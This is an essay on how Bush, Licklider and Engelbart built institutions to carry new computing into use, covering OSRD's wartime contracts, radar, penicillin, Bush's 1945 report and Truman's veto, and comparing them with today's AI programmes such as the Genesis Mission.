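# How institutions carry frontier computing into everyday use: Bush, Licklider, Engelbart and today's AI institutions

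## Bush, Licklider and Engelbart, and the question they raise

Vannevar Bush, J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart were Americans who shaped how the United States funded, organised and used advanced research in the middle of the twentieth century. Bush, an engineer, ran the government's research effort in the Second World War. Licklider, a psychologist, gave out Defense Department money for computing research in the 1960s. Engelbart, an electrical engineer, led the California laboratory that produced the computer mouse. Each built an organisation meant to bring new technology to people who had no part in inventing it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now have a similar job, with far more users and money.

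### From the frontier to everyday use

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A model that was at the frontier two or three years ago may now be a cheap product or a retired one. Everyday use means regular use by people who are not researchers, at work, at school or at home, such as a teacher planning lessons with a chatbot each week. It does not include an engineer testing the same chatbot for faults.

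Inventing something is not enough to get it used. Bush's magazine essay *As We May Think* (July 1945) gives four examples. Gottfried Leibniz invented a calculating machine with most of the essential features of the keyboard calculators of the 1940s, but building it took more labour than it could save, since a clerk with a pencil could do the same sums, and it would have broken down often. Charles Babbage had generous backing for the time but still could not afford to finish the great arithmetical machine he had designed. Gregor Mendel worked out the laws of heredity, but biology lost them for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to build on it. Medieval Europeans suffered under the short Turkish bow in the Crusades, yet failed to adopt it because they resisted something new.

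A fifth obstacle is poor administrative coordination. During the First World War, Bush developed a magnetic device for detecting submarines, but the Navy never used it effectively. Wiesner (1979), in *Vannevar Bush*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, blames faulty coordination and adds that Bush remembered the episode when he took charge of research in the Second World War.

### Three careers

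Bush (1890–1974) studied at Tufts College and received a joint MIT-Harvard doctorate in engineering in 1916. At MIT, where he taught from 1919, he and his students built analogue computers, which represent quantities by physical motion instead of digits. Their Differential Analyzer of 1931 could solve sixth-order differential equations, and other institutions built copies. He also helped found the company that became Raytheon. He rose to vice president of MIT and dean of engineering, then left to head the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body. In June 1940 he took President Roosevelt a plan of four short paragraphs for a committee on defence research, and got approval within ten minutes. The American Institute of Physics lists him as director of the committee's larger successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), from 1941 to 1946. Bush was an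 unusual government adviser because he also controlled the budget for what he advised.

Licklider (1915–1990) studied psychology, mathematics and physics at Washington University in St. Louis, and earned a doctorate at the University of Rochester by measuring how animals' brains respond to tones. *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* (Fano, 1998) describes how he moved from this work to computers. At Harvard during the war, he studied how much radio speech could be distorted before listeners stopped understanding it. He moved to MIT in 1950 and led a group of psychologists at its Lincoln Laboratory, which was developing an air-defence system. The system's operators viewed radar information on a screen and pointed to places on it with a light pen, and the computer responded immediately. Few people had used a computer like that. In 1957 he went to Bolt Beranek and Newman, then a small acoustics consultancy,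 which agreed to buy him a computer. From October 1962 to 1964 he directed the computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Defense Department body that funds long-range research, and he returned for a year in 1974. There he funded research done by other people, mostly in universities.

Engelbart (1925–2013) grew up on a small farm near Portland, Oregon, and served in the Navy as a radar technician before taking his engineering degree in 1948. *A Lifetime Pursuit*, Christina Engelbart's short biography of her father, traces his sense of purpose to 1951, when getting engaged made him think about what to do with his career. He had seen radar sets put information on a screen, and he began to picture people sitting at such screens, arranging their thoughts and working on them together. He took a doctorate at Berkeley in 1955 and stayed to teach until a colleague warned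 him that he would be an acting assistant professor forever if he kept talking about his "wild ideas". In 1957 he joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in Menlo Park, and from 1963 he had money for a laboratory there. As its head he hired the staff and set the direction, but he depended throughout on sponsors such as Licklider.

### The memex

Bush wrote "As We May Think" as World War II was ending. In it he proposed that scientists use the peace to give people command of the knowledge they had accumulated. Researchers were publishing more than anyone could read, and libraries made their work hard to find. An index put each document in one place, under a letter or a number, and a reader who had found one item had to start a new search to reach a related one. Bush argued that the mind works by association, jumping straight from one item to the next,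 and he thought a machine could do something similar.

Bush called the machine the memex. It was an imaginary desk with slanting screens on top, a keyboard, and a store of microfilm inside, so compact that a user who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. The owner would buy books and newspapers on film, photograph notes and letters into the store, call up a volume by typing its code, and turn the pages with a lever. Bush considered all of this conventional and cared most about linking documents. The user would put two documents side by side on the screens and tap a key, and the memex would mark each film with dots giving the index number of the other. Afterwards, whenever one document was in view, the user could press a button to bring up the other.

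A chain of such links made a named "trail" that its maker could copy. Bush imagined a man who wonders why the Turkish bow did better than the English longbow in the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, and adds a page of his own analysis. Years later the subject comes up in conversation with a friend, and he copies the whole trail for the friend to insert in his own memex.

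Bush's other users are a lawyer, a patent attorney, a physician, a chemist and a historian, so the everyday use he had in mind was the daily work of educated professionals. He also considered price, and estimated that the film for an entire *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost a nickel and could be mailed anywhere for a cent.

The memex was never built. In 1936 Bush had started work on a related machine, the Rapid Selector, which searched microfilm by scanning a coded index with photocells, but the Navy moved the two men working on it to code-breaking. Twenty years after the essay, he helped to launch Project INTREX, an MIT attempt to build such technology for libraries. According to Wiesner, the project showed that engineers could solve the technical problems, but the economic ones remained, as Bush had feared. Bush had given weapons research an organisation with the money and authority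 to bring its products into use, but he never did the same for the memex.

Engelbart came across the essay that same autumn. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he found it in *Life* magazine's reprint, in a Red Cross library on the Philippine island of Leyte. In May 1962 he wrote to Bush for permission to quote from it at length. In that letter, *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* (Engelbart, 1962), he described rereading the essay about three years earlier and being startled at how closely his own aims followed it. He wrote only that the essay had "probably influenced me quite basically". That caution seems right, because the claim rests on his memory across almost seventeen years, and the essay did not show up in his work until about 1959 or 1960.

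It is harder to settle how much Bush influenced anyone else. An article on the South African site Stuff lists Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" for linked documents, with Engelbart among the people Bush is thought to have inspired. But the Computer History Museum holds that Nelson reached the idea independently, and it finds earlier versions of Bush's own vision in the writings of Paul Otlet and H.G. Wells. Bush's essay set out the goal unusually clearly, but several people were already moving toward it.

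### Augmentation and automation

Engelbart replaced the microfilm with a digital computer and widened the purpose. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the Air Force, defines augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for the purpose at hand, and solve it. The person might work faster or better, or solve a problem that had looked hopeless. Engelbart gave the example of an architect working at a screen to design a house on a steep hillside. The architect draws and revises, and the computer shows the site from any angle. When the computer calculates, for example, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, the architect decides what to do about it.

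Augmentation improves what people can do with tools and methods, while automation has a machine do the task alone. Engelbart sorted the means of augmentation into four classes: artifacts (physical tools, including computers), language (the concepts and symbols people think with), methodology (ways of organising work) and training. A better computer improves only the first, and most of the possible benefit is lost if nobody revises the working methods or teaches the new skills. This explains the gap between invention and use more generally than any of Bush's anecdotes. Christina Engelbart writes that her father expected digital tools to advance much faster than everything else on the list, and to push people toward automating when they could have been augmenting.

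The distinction persists in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (Stefik, 2024), which separates tools that help people solve problems together from AI that uses its intelligence to do things for them. One chatbot can now serve either purpose. A lawyer can ask it to find the weak points in a brief or to write the brief.

### Who counts as an institution builder

An institution builder sets up or reshapes an organisation that outlasts a single project. A technology-literate one also has enough first-hand technical experience to judge research and researchers. The definition excludes inventors who work alone and administrators who must rely entirely on specialists' judgement. Bush and Licklider fit without much argument, but two other cases are harder to classify.

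Robert Taylor (1932–2017) funded research and managed researchers, and is not famous for inventing anything. He did have a technical background. He had worked as an engineer for aircraft and defence companies, according to History of Computer Communications' *Robert Taylor*, and did graduate work in psychoacoustics, Licklider's old field. Weber (2013), in *Robert W. Taylor, 2013 CHM Fellow*, writes that when Taylor learned the university computer accepted data only on punched cards and returned results hours later, he refused to use it and did his whole thesis on a desk calculator. As a NASA manager in the early 1960s he gave Engelbart a grant, which Taylor's obituary, *Computer pioneer Robert W. Taylor dies at 85* (2017), singles out. He ran ARPA's computing office from 1966, and in 1970 he went to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center to help start its computer science laboratory. There he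 regularly dismissed the quarter of his staff whom their colleagues rated lowest.

Taylor passes, which shows that "literate" has to mean having judgement about ideas and people. His case also shows that a builder can succeed in building a system without bringing it into everyday use. Taylor's group put windows, the mouse, email and laser printing into one working system, but Xerox made money mainly on the printers. Companies such as Apple and Microsoft brought most of the rest to the public.

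Engelbart is the more awkward case. According to the Computer History Museum, his laboratory grew to about 50 people, then lost grants and staff, many of whom went to Taylor, until SRI sold it to the computer services company Tymshare in 1977. The museum also observes that Engelbart, in a sense, built only one big thing in his career, and a strict reading of the definition would exclude him for that reason. But the laboratory survived changes of sponsor over some fourteen years, and the information centre it set up for ARPA's early computer network continued at SRI after the sale. Including him also makes it possible to study why such organisations fail, which a definition limited to those that flourished would prevent.

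### Reach, usefulness and safety

All three men worked largely with public money. The most capable AI models now belong to companies, which have gained users very quickly. In June 2026 the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users faster than any app before it (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). At the end of July, OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

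Google's count came two weeks later. Its Gemini assistant had passed a billion monthly users, although its new flagship model was overdue and rivals had released models that many considered stronger, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. Google's main asset was its existing audience, since it could offer the assistant to people who used its other products.

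Getting the technology to people was the hard part for Leibniz and Babbage, and for Bush with the memex. It has been fairly easy for chatbots, and the harder questions now are about what happens once people use them. Monthly user counts include everyone who opened the app, whether a student learned some algebra or copied the answer, and whether a patient got sound advice or a confident mistake. TechSpot's headline paired the billion users with worsening public feeling about AI. The three careers bear on what an organisation has to do, besides advancing the technology, to leave ordinary users better off.

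Bush, Licklider, Engelbart and the people around them relied on five strategies:

- **Contract research:** a government pays, and universities or companies do the work.
- **Funding led by a researcher:** an official who knows the field chooses a goal and picks the people to pursue it.
- **A laboratory that uses its own tools:** the staff do their daily work on the system they are building.
- **Shared access:** many people use a scarce and expensive machine at once.
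- **Help for users:** somebody trains people and fits the technology to the work they already do.

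## Research by contract: Bush's wartime office

Until 1940 the United States paid for most science without contracting universities or companies to do research. Government laboratories, such as the Navy's, employed their own scientists. Charitable foundations such as Rockefeller and Carnegie gave grants, usually for research on fundamental questions. The armed services bought equipment as ordinary customers, specifying a product and paying on delivery. Under a research contract, the government picks the problem, leaves the method to the contractor, and pays even if nothing works.

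Before the war, the federal government had rarely funded outside research except in agriculture. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) attribute this to a conflict that nobody had yet needed to settle, between scientists' desire for autonomy and taxpayers' right to know what they were paying for. Gross and Sampat reconstructed the history of Bush's agency from its contract records in the National Archives and from the accounts of the people who ran it.

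### The committee and its divisions

Bush's four-paragraph plan became the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) on June 27, 1940, about two weeks after he took it to Roosevelt. Bush chaired the committee. The other members were the presidents of Harvard, MIT and Bell Labs, a Caltech physicist, the Commissioner of Patents, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. Those eight people were the entire staff, and the committee's money came from the president's discretionary budget.

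At its first meeting, on July 2, the committee divided the work into five subjects and decided to place it with outside institutions. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) says universities were chosen over government laboratories and industry for many major projects, the first such choice in the nation's history. Using universities was also quick, because many researchers could keep using the buildings and equipment they already had. That summer the committee surveyed universities' facilities, staff and current work, and its divisions used the resulting list, nicknamed "the Bible", to find contractors. They looked for institutions that could start with the fewest new people and the least new equipment, and put speed and quality ahead of cost or an even spread across the country.

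NDRC started more than 200 projects in its first year, but its work on a device ended once it had shown that the device was feasible. It also did no medical research, although disease had killed more American servicemen than wounds had in nearly every earlier war. In June 1941 Roosevelt therefore created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which absorbed NDRC, added a Committee on Medical Research, took on development as well as research, and got its money from Congress. At its peak OSRD had about 1,500 people, 850 of them full-time paid employees.

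Civilian scientists ran OSRD at every level, and many had never managed research before. In NDRC's divisions, small specialist sections worked out proposals with military officers who knew the problem in the field. Each proposal named possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision, sometimes immediately if the request was urgent. For the medical committee, laboratories sent in the proposals instead, and more than thirty panels of medical researchers reviewed them and gave them letter grades. This was an early large-scale use of peer review.

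Bush's first condition for any project was that it help win the war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry because he thought the bomb had a better chance of being ready in time. When nobody knew which approach would work, OSRD often paid for several at once. In May 1942 it was backing five methods of making the material for a bomb. It had dropped one by the following spring and dropped another soon after.

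Bush had promised to supplement military research, not replace it, but the Naval Research Laboratory still treated NDRC as a competitor, and he had to win over other Navy offices to get around the laboratory. OSRD also never fully solved the problem of frequent turnover among the military liaison officers, who kept each project in touch with its eventual users.

### What the contracts said

A contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report its findings by a set date. OSRD set the objective and let the contractor choose the method, which Bush called "giving a man his head". Gross and Sampat quote the historian Daniel Fox's description of these agreements as "part contract and part grant". OSRD could review a project within a week and send a letter of intent, so work began weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. Contracts often ran for only six months, with an informal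 understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Researchers were therefore free in their daily work, while OSRD could regularly decide whether to end a project.

The contracts also had to cover overhead, the running costs such as heating, accounts and the library that belong to no single project. OSRD's principle was "no profit, no loss". It paid universities an extra 50% of the salaries on a contract and companies an extra 100%, because it expected companies to pay taxes, according to *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank IFP. The flat rates were easy to administer, but they overpaid some institutions and underpaid others. The historian Roger Geiger writes that universities in general were slow to see what federal research money could do for them, though the atomic scientists were not.

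The argument over overhead continues. Universities now negotiate individual rates, generally 30% to 70%, which apply to more costs than salaries alone. In 2025 four federal agencies tried to impose a 15% rate, but Congress had blocked them by January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026).

Patents caused more trouble. Under NDRC's first contracts the government alone decided whether to patent an invention and who would own it, and several companies refused to sign. NDRC was asking them to put their best people on its problems at cost, often in their own line of business, and a company could have been barred from using its own staff's invention while the government licensed it to a competitor. After long negotiations NDRC wrote a second clause for these companies and kept the original for other cases.

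| | Short-form clause (the original) | Long-form clause (the compromise) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the patent | The government, unless it chose not to file | The contractor, if it chose to file |
| What the other side received | Whatever rights the government decided to grant | A permanent, royalty-free licence for military and defence uses |
| Where OSRD used it | Large university laboratories that it had equipped, medical research, and nuclear fission once a bomb looked possible | Mainly contracts with companies |

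NDRC also asked companies for a licence covering every government use, but failed to get it. Generally, the government owned the results where it had paid to create the laboratory, and gave up ownership where a company brought its own know-how. In radar, the largest programme, 86% of the money went to contracts under the short form.

### The scale, and who received the money

Bush's organisation spent $6.2 million in the 1940–41 fiscal year, $39.6 million in the next and $142.5 million in 1942–43. By mid-1946 it had spent more than $536 million (more than $9 billion in 2022 prices) on more than 2,500 contracts. By October 1941 the work already involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists.

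Most of the money went to a few states and institutions. Ten states received 94% of NDRC's spending and 89% of the medical committee's. MIT alone received $107 million, or 23% of OSRD's research money, and Caltech received 17%, almost all of it for one large laboratory at each. The ten largest company contractors together received 12.5%.

### From laboratory to user: radar

Radar detects ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. Physicists understood the principle before the war, but equipment for very high frequencies was too primitive for military use. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission brought the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of microwaves, to the United States, and NDRC set up a laboratory at MIT to develop it. MIT had a few scientists with microwave experience, could attract more, and was close to the sea and an airport for testing. NDRC's leaders also had close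 ties to MIT, which may have influenced the choice. Work began in November, months before the contract was final. By January the staff were testing radar sets on MIT's roofs, and in February the Army requested sets for its planes. The staff grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people.

At first the scientists expected to hand rough working models to manufacturers and move on. But few companies knew how to make the parts, so manufacturers sent engineers to MIT to learn about each device and draw up plans, and the laboratory's researchers followed it through production. For OSRD as a whole, an Engineering and Transition Office found companies to make test batches, which could be a single radar set or thousands of rockets.

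OSRD also sent scientists into the field with its equipment, because military testers working without experts often misused a device or drew the wrong conclusion from a trial. Its Office of Field Service began with these tests and later helped troops use finished equipment. The staff had to keep soldiers from giving up on a device that failed at first, or from relying on it for jobs it could not do. Radar staff at the front and at military bases worked out tactics and maintenance routines and trained operators. By 1945 the armed services had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, about twenty times what OSRD had spent on radar research.

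### From laboratory to user: penicillin

Penicillin also reached civilians, but OSRD paid for much less of the work. Alexander Fleming found in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. A decade later, Howard Florey's laboratory at Oxford purified the active substance but could not make enough to test on people. In 1941 Florey came to the United States, where the chairman of OSRD's medical committee promised to help.

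The committee pursued synthetic and natural penicillin at the same time. Chemists hoped to make the synthetic drug from scratch, and the committee made research agreements for this work with nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Some of the company contracts provided no money and served mainly to ease the sharing of patents and information. Natural penicillin, which came from the mould, was hard to produce. An Agriculture Department laboratory worked on getting more from the mould, while four reluctant drug companies worked on manufacturing with their own money. The committee gave the companies evidence that the drug worked, passed information between them, and arranged waivers so they could cooperate without antitrust trouble.

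Penicillin was scarce at first, so the companies agreed to let the committee organise the testing. Hospitals received the drug free in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. Two-thirds of OSRD's $2.4 million for natural penicillin went to the Massachusetts hospital that held the main testing contract. Another agency, the War Production Board, then recruited about 20 companies to mass-produce the drug, and a government corporation helped pay for the plants. The synthetic programme never succeeded during the war, but the fear that it would may have discouraged some companies from building plants for the natural drug.

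Gross and Sampat write that by 1943 there was enough penicillin for the troops and for civilians, but their own output figures suggest a later date. At about a million units per patient, companies made enough to treat about 425 patients in December 1943, 117,500 in June 1944 and 650,000 in June 1945. The price of a million units fell from $200 to under $10. Companies built the plants partly because the military wanted the drug in bulk, and civilians benefited from the added capacity.

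The speed of wartime medical research also harmed people. Researchers on some of the committee's contracts, such as those for malaria drugs or an influenza vaccine, ran tests on prisoners and people living in institutions, which the law would not allow now.

### The effect on later invention

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, asked whether this surge in funding changed American invention over the following decades. They collected records of 2,254 OSRD contracts with 461 contractors (a lower count than in their history of the agency) and of the resulting patents. With patents from the Manhattan Project and other records, they identified 3,137 inventions that OSRD had funded and patented. They matched these to all US patents granted from 1920 to 1979.

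Their unit of comparison is a cluster, meaning one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. For each cluster they calculated an "OSRD rate", the share of its patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. If inventors in a county filed 200 electronics patents in those years and OSRD had paid for 20, the rate is 10%. They then estimated:

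ln(patents<sub>ict</sub>) = Σ<sub>t</sub> β<sub>t</sub> · ln(OSRD rate<sub>ic</sub>) · year<sub>t</sub> + α<sub>ic</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>ict</sub>

Here *i* is the county, *c* the field and *t* the year, from 1930 to 1970. The term α removes permanent differences between clusters, such as one county always having patented more than another. The term δ removes changes that affected every cluster in a given year, and ε is the remaining error. Each β measures how patenting in one year varied with the OSRD rate, relative to 1930.

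Before 1940, the clusters that would later have higher OSRD rates grew no faster than the others. They surged during the war and fell back when it ended. Then they began to grow rapidly, and their lead was still widening in 1970. Doubling a cluster's OSRD rate was associated with about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In a separate comparison with clusters that had no OSRD patents, the most heavily funded quarter produced 40% to 50% more patents a year by 1970, though Gross and Sampat give 60% at one point. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell almost to their prewar level, and by 1965 exceeded ten times that level.

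OSRD chose strong institutions, which might have pulled ahead anyway. The matching trends before 1940 make that less likely, and the result holds when Gross and Sampat leave out leading states such as California and Massachusetts. They cannot rule out that places with the best physicists would have gained most from the postwar electronics boom even without OSRD.

Gross and Sampat tested possible reasons why the effect lasted so long after OSRD closed. Patents that cited OSRD's accounted for little of the growth, as did the companies and researchers it had funded. Continued federal money was another possible reason, since the Cold War brought a great deal of defence research to the same places. But the OSRD effect was about the same size when they controlled for the share of each cluster's postwar patents that the government had funded, and when they looked separately at clusters with none,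 a little and a lot of such funding.

The remaining explanation was agglomeration, the tendency of companies and skilled people to gather where others in their field already are. The evidence fits this well. In heavily funded clusters, established local companies patented more, companies arrived from other places and fields, and new ones formed. The largest patent holder's share shrank, and inventors cited their neighbours' patents more often. However, federal money was still arriving, and government-funded patents in these clusters grew about as fast as private ones. The tests also track research money, not sales, so they cannot show how much these companies depended on the Pentagon as a customer. Gross and Sampat make a good case that the growth did not require continued research funding, but a weaker case that it happened without the government.

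The gains also came entirely from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Patenting in lightly funded clusters declined after the war, so some of the growth may have been invention that moved from one place to another. But it seems that not all of it was, because by 1970 US patenting had grown over 50% more than patenting abroad in the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily. Counties that had done OSRD research in an electrical manufacturing industry had about 90% more jobs in that industry in 1980, but Gross and Sampat had no prewar figures to compare and could not tell new jobs from jobs drawn away from other counties.

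Patents are a poor measure of everyday use. Ordinary people probably used penicillin more than anything else OSRD worked on, but it produced almost no patents beyond a few from the Agriculture Department. The radar training and the field scientists' advice produced none. A company can also patent a device that nobody buys. The study is good evidence that contract research can build a lasting industry in a region, but it doesn't show how many people outside that industry were better off.

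### Limits of the wartime case

Gross and Sampat think OSRD's methods suit emergencies best. The war made it worth paying for several approaches at once and building factories before anyone knew which approach would work. It also made companies and universities willing to drop their own plans. Bush warned in his 1945 report on peacetime science against carrying over wartime methods.

OSRD's customers were also unusual because nearly all of them were military. There were many, including all the armed services and some Allied governments. A military customer can order people to use a product, which nobody can do with a product meant for households. American soldiers disliked the malaria drug atabrine because the version made in the United States upset their stomachs and discoloured their skin. After researchers showed in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur essentially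 ordered its use, and malaria cases dropped sharply.

Much of the evidence on how well OSRD worked comes from people with a stake in its reputation, including its secretary and James Conant, who ran NDRC after Bush. Gross and Sampat advise caution with these accounts. Critics at the time, notably Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia, objected to the concentration of money. The patent study suggests that the regional gaps this concentration opened kept widening for at least 25 years.

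### The Genesis Mission

OSRD's closest current counterpart in AI is the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy runs the programme, which is to include a shared AI platform for researchers. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that set it up, calls for at least 20 scientific challenges in fields from nuclear fusion to biotechnology. That range makes OSRD a better comparison than the Manhattan Project, which President Trump uses in the order.

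The government pays for part of this work through the Genesis Mission. In the summer of 2026, a $293 million funding round produced 278 awards to research teams. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, puts the whole effort at $5 billion, with contributions from several agencies. Applications came from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), although that does not show where the money went. In October the department added 18 projects, for a first-year total of 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports $159 million for the 12 larger ones, or about $13 million each.

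It is less clear how much of this is new money. An executive order cannot provide funding or legal authority, as the legal research group LawAI points out, so the programme depends on Congress and on agencies' existing funds and authority. Darío Gil, who leads the programme, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

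AI companies also contribute resources, which reverses the usual OSRD arrangement. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that eleven companies have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google are also contributing. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply for the $293 million round, and more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits took part in the first awards.

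The nearest wartime parallel is natural penicillin, where drug companies spent their own money for patriotic, reputational or competitive reasons. But researchers can spend computing credits only on the donor's products, and may keep buying those products after the credits run out. The $2.4 billion is therefore partly a gift to science and partly a way to win customers.

Ownership of results is less settled than it was under OSRD. The order requires the Secretary of Energy to write policies on who owns, licenses and commercialises the results, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments, but it does not set the terms. Bush's committee wrote its terms first, then learned from companies' refusals what they would accept. Ownership may be harder to settle now, because a single discovery could depend on a company's model, a university's scientists and the government's data.

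The intended users are scientists in national laboratories, universities and companies. They are closer to the professionals Bush had in mind for the memex than to the soldiers who used radar or the patients who took penicillin. The order provides for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships with training on the platform. The Secretary must report each year on how many people use the platform and on any products that reach the market. The order creates no equivalent of the Office of Field Service to help people outside research use what the scientists produce.

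## Whether basic research finds its own uses

OSRD was an emergency agency, and before the war ended Roosevelt began to ask what should follow it. On November 17, 1944, he wrote to Bush with four questions about publishing wartime research, continuing the medical work, supporting research in peacetime and finding talented young scientists. He hoped OSRD's experience could improve health, create jobs and raise living standards. Bush consulted four committees and sent his reply on July 5, 1945, the same month his essay on the memex appeared. Roosevelt had died in April, so it went to Harry Truman.

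Bush (1945), in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, proposed a permanent agency, the National Research Foundation, to pay for research in universities and nonprofit institutes and for scholarships in science. His case has four premises:

1. Basic research, which scientists do "without thought of practical ends", drives technical progress.
2. Industry will not pay for enough of it, so the government must.
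3. Scientists should decide what to study and how.
4. The public benefits when others apply the results.

### Basic research as the source of technology

Bush described basic research as "scientific capital", a store of knowledge that engineers and companies draw on. Nobody could predict which studies would prove useful, he wrote, but some certainly would. His examples of what science had made possible included radio, air conditioning, synthetic fibres and plastics, whose industries employed millions of people in 1939 and had not existed at the end of the First World War. American inventors of the nineteenth century could build on European discoveries, but Bush argued that Europe would be in no condition to supply new ones after the Second World War.

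Practical problems often lead to basic discoveries, as when Louis Pasteur investigated why wine spoiled. Such cases count against Bush's claim that new products come from research "in the purest realms of science". They are consistent with his weaker claim that industry "would eventually stagnate" if the country neglected basic research for long, since that can be true whatever prompts the research.

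Later writers turned Bush's argument into the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then products, then public benefit. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), a paper for economists who want to influence policy, credits the model to Bush and names Donald Stokes among the critics of its division between basic and applied research.

Bush thought technology depended on basic research, but he did not think research would turn into useful products unaided. He wrote that supporting basic research and training scientists was the "simplest and most effective way" for the government to strengthen industrial research. But he also wrote that science could serve the national welfare "only as a member of a team", and he asked for clearer tax rules on research spending and expected reforms to the patent system.

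In 1997, the political scientist Stokes proposed replacing the single line from basic to applied research with two separate questions: whether researchers seek fundamental understanding, and whether they have a use in mind.

| | No use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeking fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom | Pasteur's work on why wine spoiled |
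| **Not seeking it** | Collecting facts out of curiosity, as a birdwatcher does | Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting |

The top right cell, which Stokes called "Pasteur's quadrant", does not fit naturally on Bush's line. But Bush had noticed this kind of work. When describing the existing agencies, he wrote that much government science was "intermediate in character", with practical aims that often called for long and fundamental investigation. He then designed the new foundation mainly for research without practical aims.

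Bush's own wartime agency had worked in nearly the opposite way, choosing a military problem and paying people to solve it. His explanation was that the war had used up knowledge without replacing it. "We have been living on our fat," he wrote. Many of the leading radar scientists had studied the atomic nucleus before the war, and wartime medicine drew on a backlog of earlier research.

Penicillin partly supports Bush's argument. Fleming made his observation before anyone was trying to develop the drug, but turning it into a drug took a directed effort. Bush himself credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in a fraction of the usual time. Gross and Sampat found lasting gains in places with OSRD contracts, which also weakens Bush's view that war research only used up existing knowledge.

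### Who pays for it

By Bush's figures, industry's annual research spending rose from $116 million to $240 million between 1930 and 1940, while spending by colleges and universities rose from $20 million to $31 million. Almost all the industrial money went to applied research. Bush was confident that companies would turn new knowledge into products because they could profit from it, but he expected them to neglect basic research, which he called "essentially noncommercial in nature".

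Companies now spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and higher education spend together, according to *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026) by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. Most of this money has historically gone to the late stages of product development, but businesses also fund a third of the country's basic research, up from 19% in 2000, according to Donovan (2026) in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*.

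These figures do not refute Bush's premise, because companies choose which basic research to fund. Donovan points out that they mostly enter early-stage research where it serves their business, as in AI and quantum computing. They have little reason to look for new physics in deep space, or to study the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, unless they know it might lead to an obesity treatment. Kratsios agrees that mid-twentieth-century private investors would never have paid for particle accelerators. Bush was wrong about how much basic research companies would eventually fund, but his reason for expecting gaps still holds.

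### Who decides: Bush, Kilgore and Truman

Bush called it "of the utmost importance" that universities and institutes control their own research policy, staff and methods. The foundation he proposed would run no laboratories. The president would choose its nine unpaid members, who would appoint the director. The foundation would have steady funds so that it could commit money for five years or more, and scientists could then plan long projects without officials asking each year what use the projects were.

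Senator Harley Kilgore, who had objected to the concentration of OSRD's money, disagreed with Bush about who should be in charge. Kilgore wanted a foundation that answered to political authority, while Bush wanted one that scientists ran, according to *A New Endless Frontier* (2026) by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an advocacy group that campaigns on technology and national power.

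Kilgore's two concerns were connected. If scientists award money on merit alone, most of it will probably go to the universities that are already strongest, as it did during the war. Spreading it more widely requires someone with the authority to insist on it, usually a politician.

Bush partly addressed this concern by proposing that the foundation support promising institutions as well as proven ones. He also wanted the country to build up weaker medical schools, especially in regions without strong medical research, but he did not propose a fixed share for any state. Congress took up the concern again decades later, and in 1979 the National Science Foundation (NSF) created a programme to build research capacity in states that received little of its money.

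Congress passed a bill for a foundation in 1947, the Senate by 79 votes to 8, and Truman vetoed it on August 6. His memorandum is mostly about accountability (Truman Library, 1947). The bill would have given the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year. They would have chosen an executive committee of nine, which would normally have appointed the director. Truman objected that this put two layers of part-time boards between the president and the director. He wrote that the bill would leave national policy and large public funds to "essentially private citizens".

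Truman also saw a conflict of interest, because most of the members would work for institutions that could apply for the foundation's grants. People would suspect favouritism however honest the members were. He thought eminent scientists should advise the full-time officials who made the decisions. He did not think the veto would hurt science much, because the bill gave the foundation no new money for research, only what other agencies might transfer to it.

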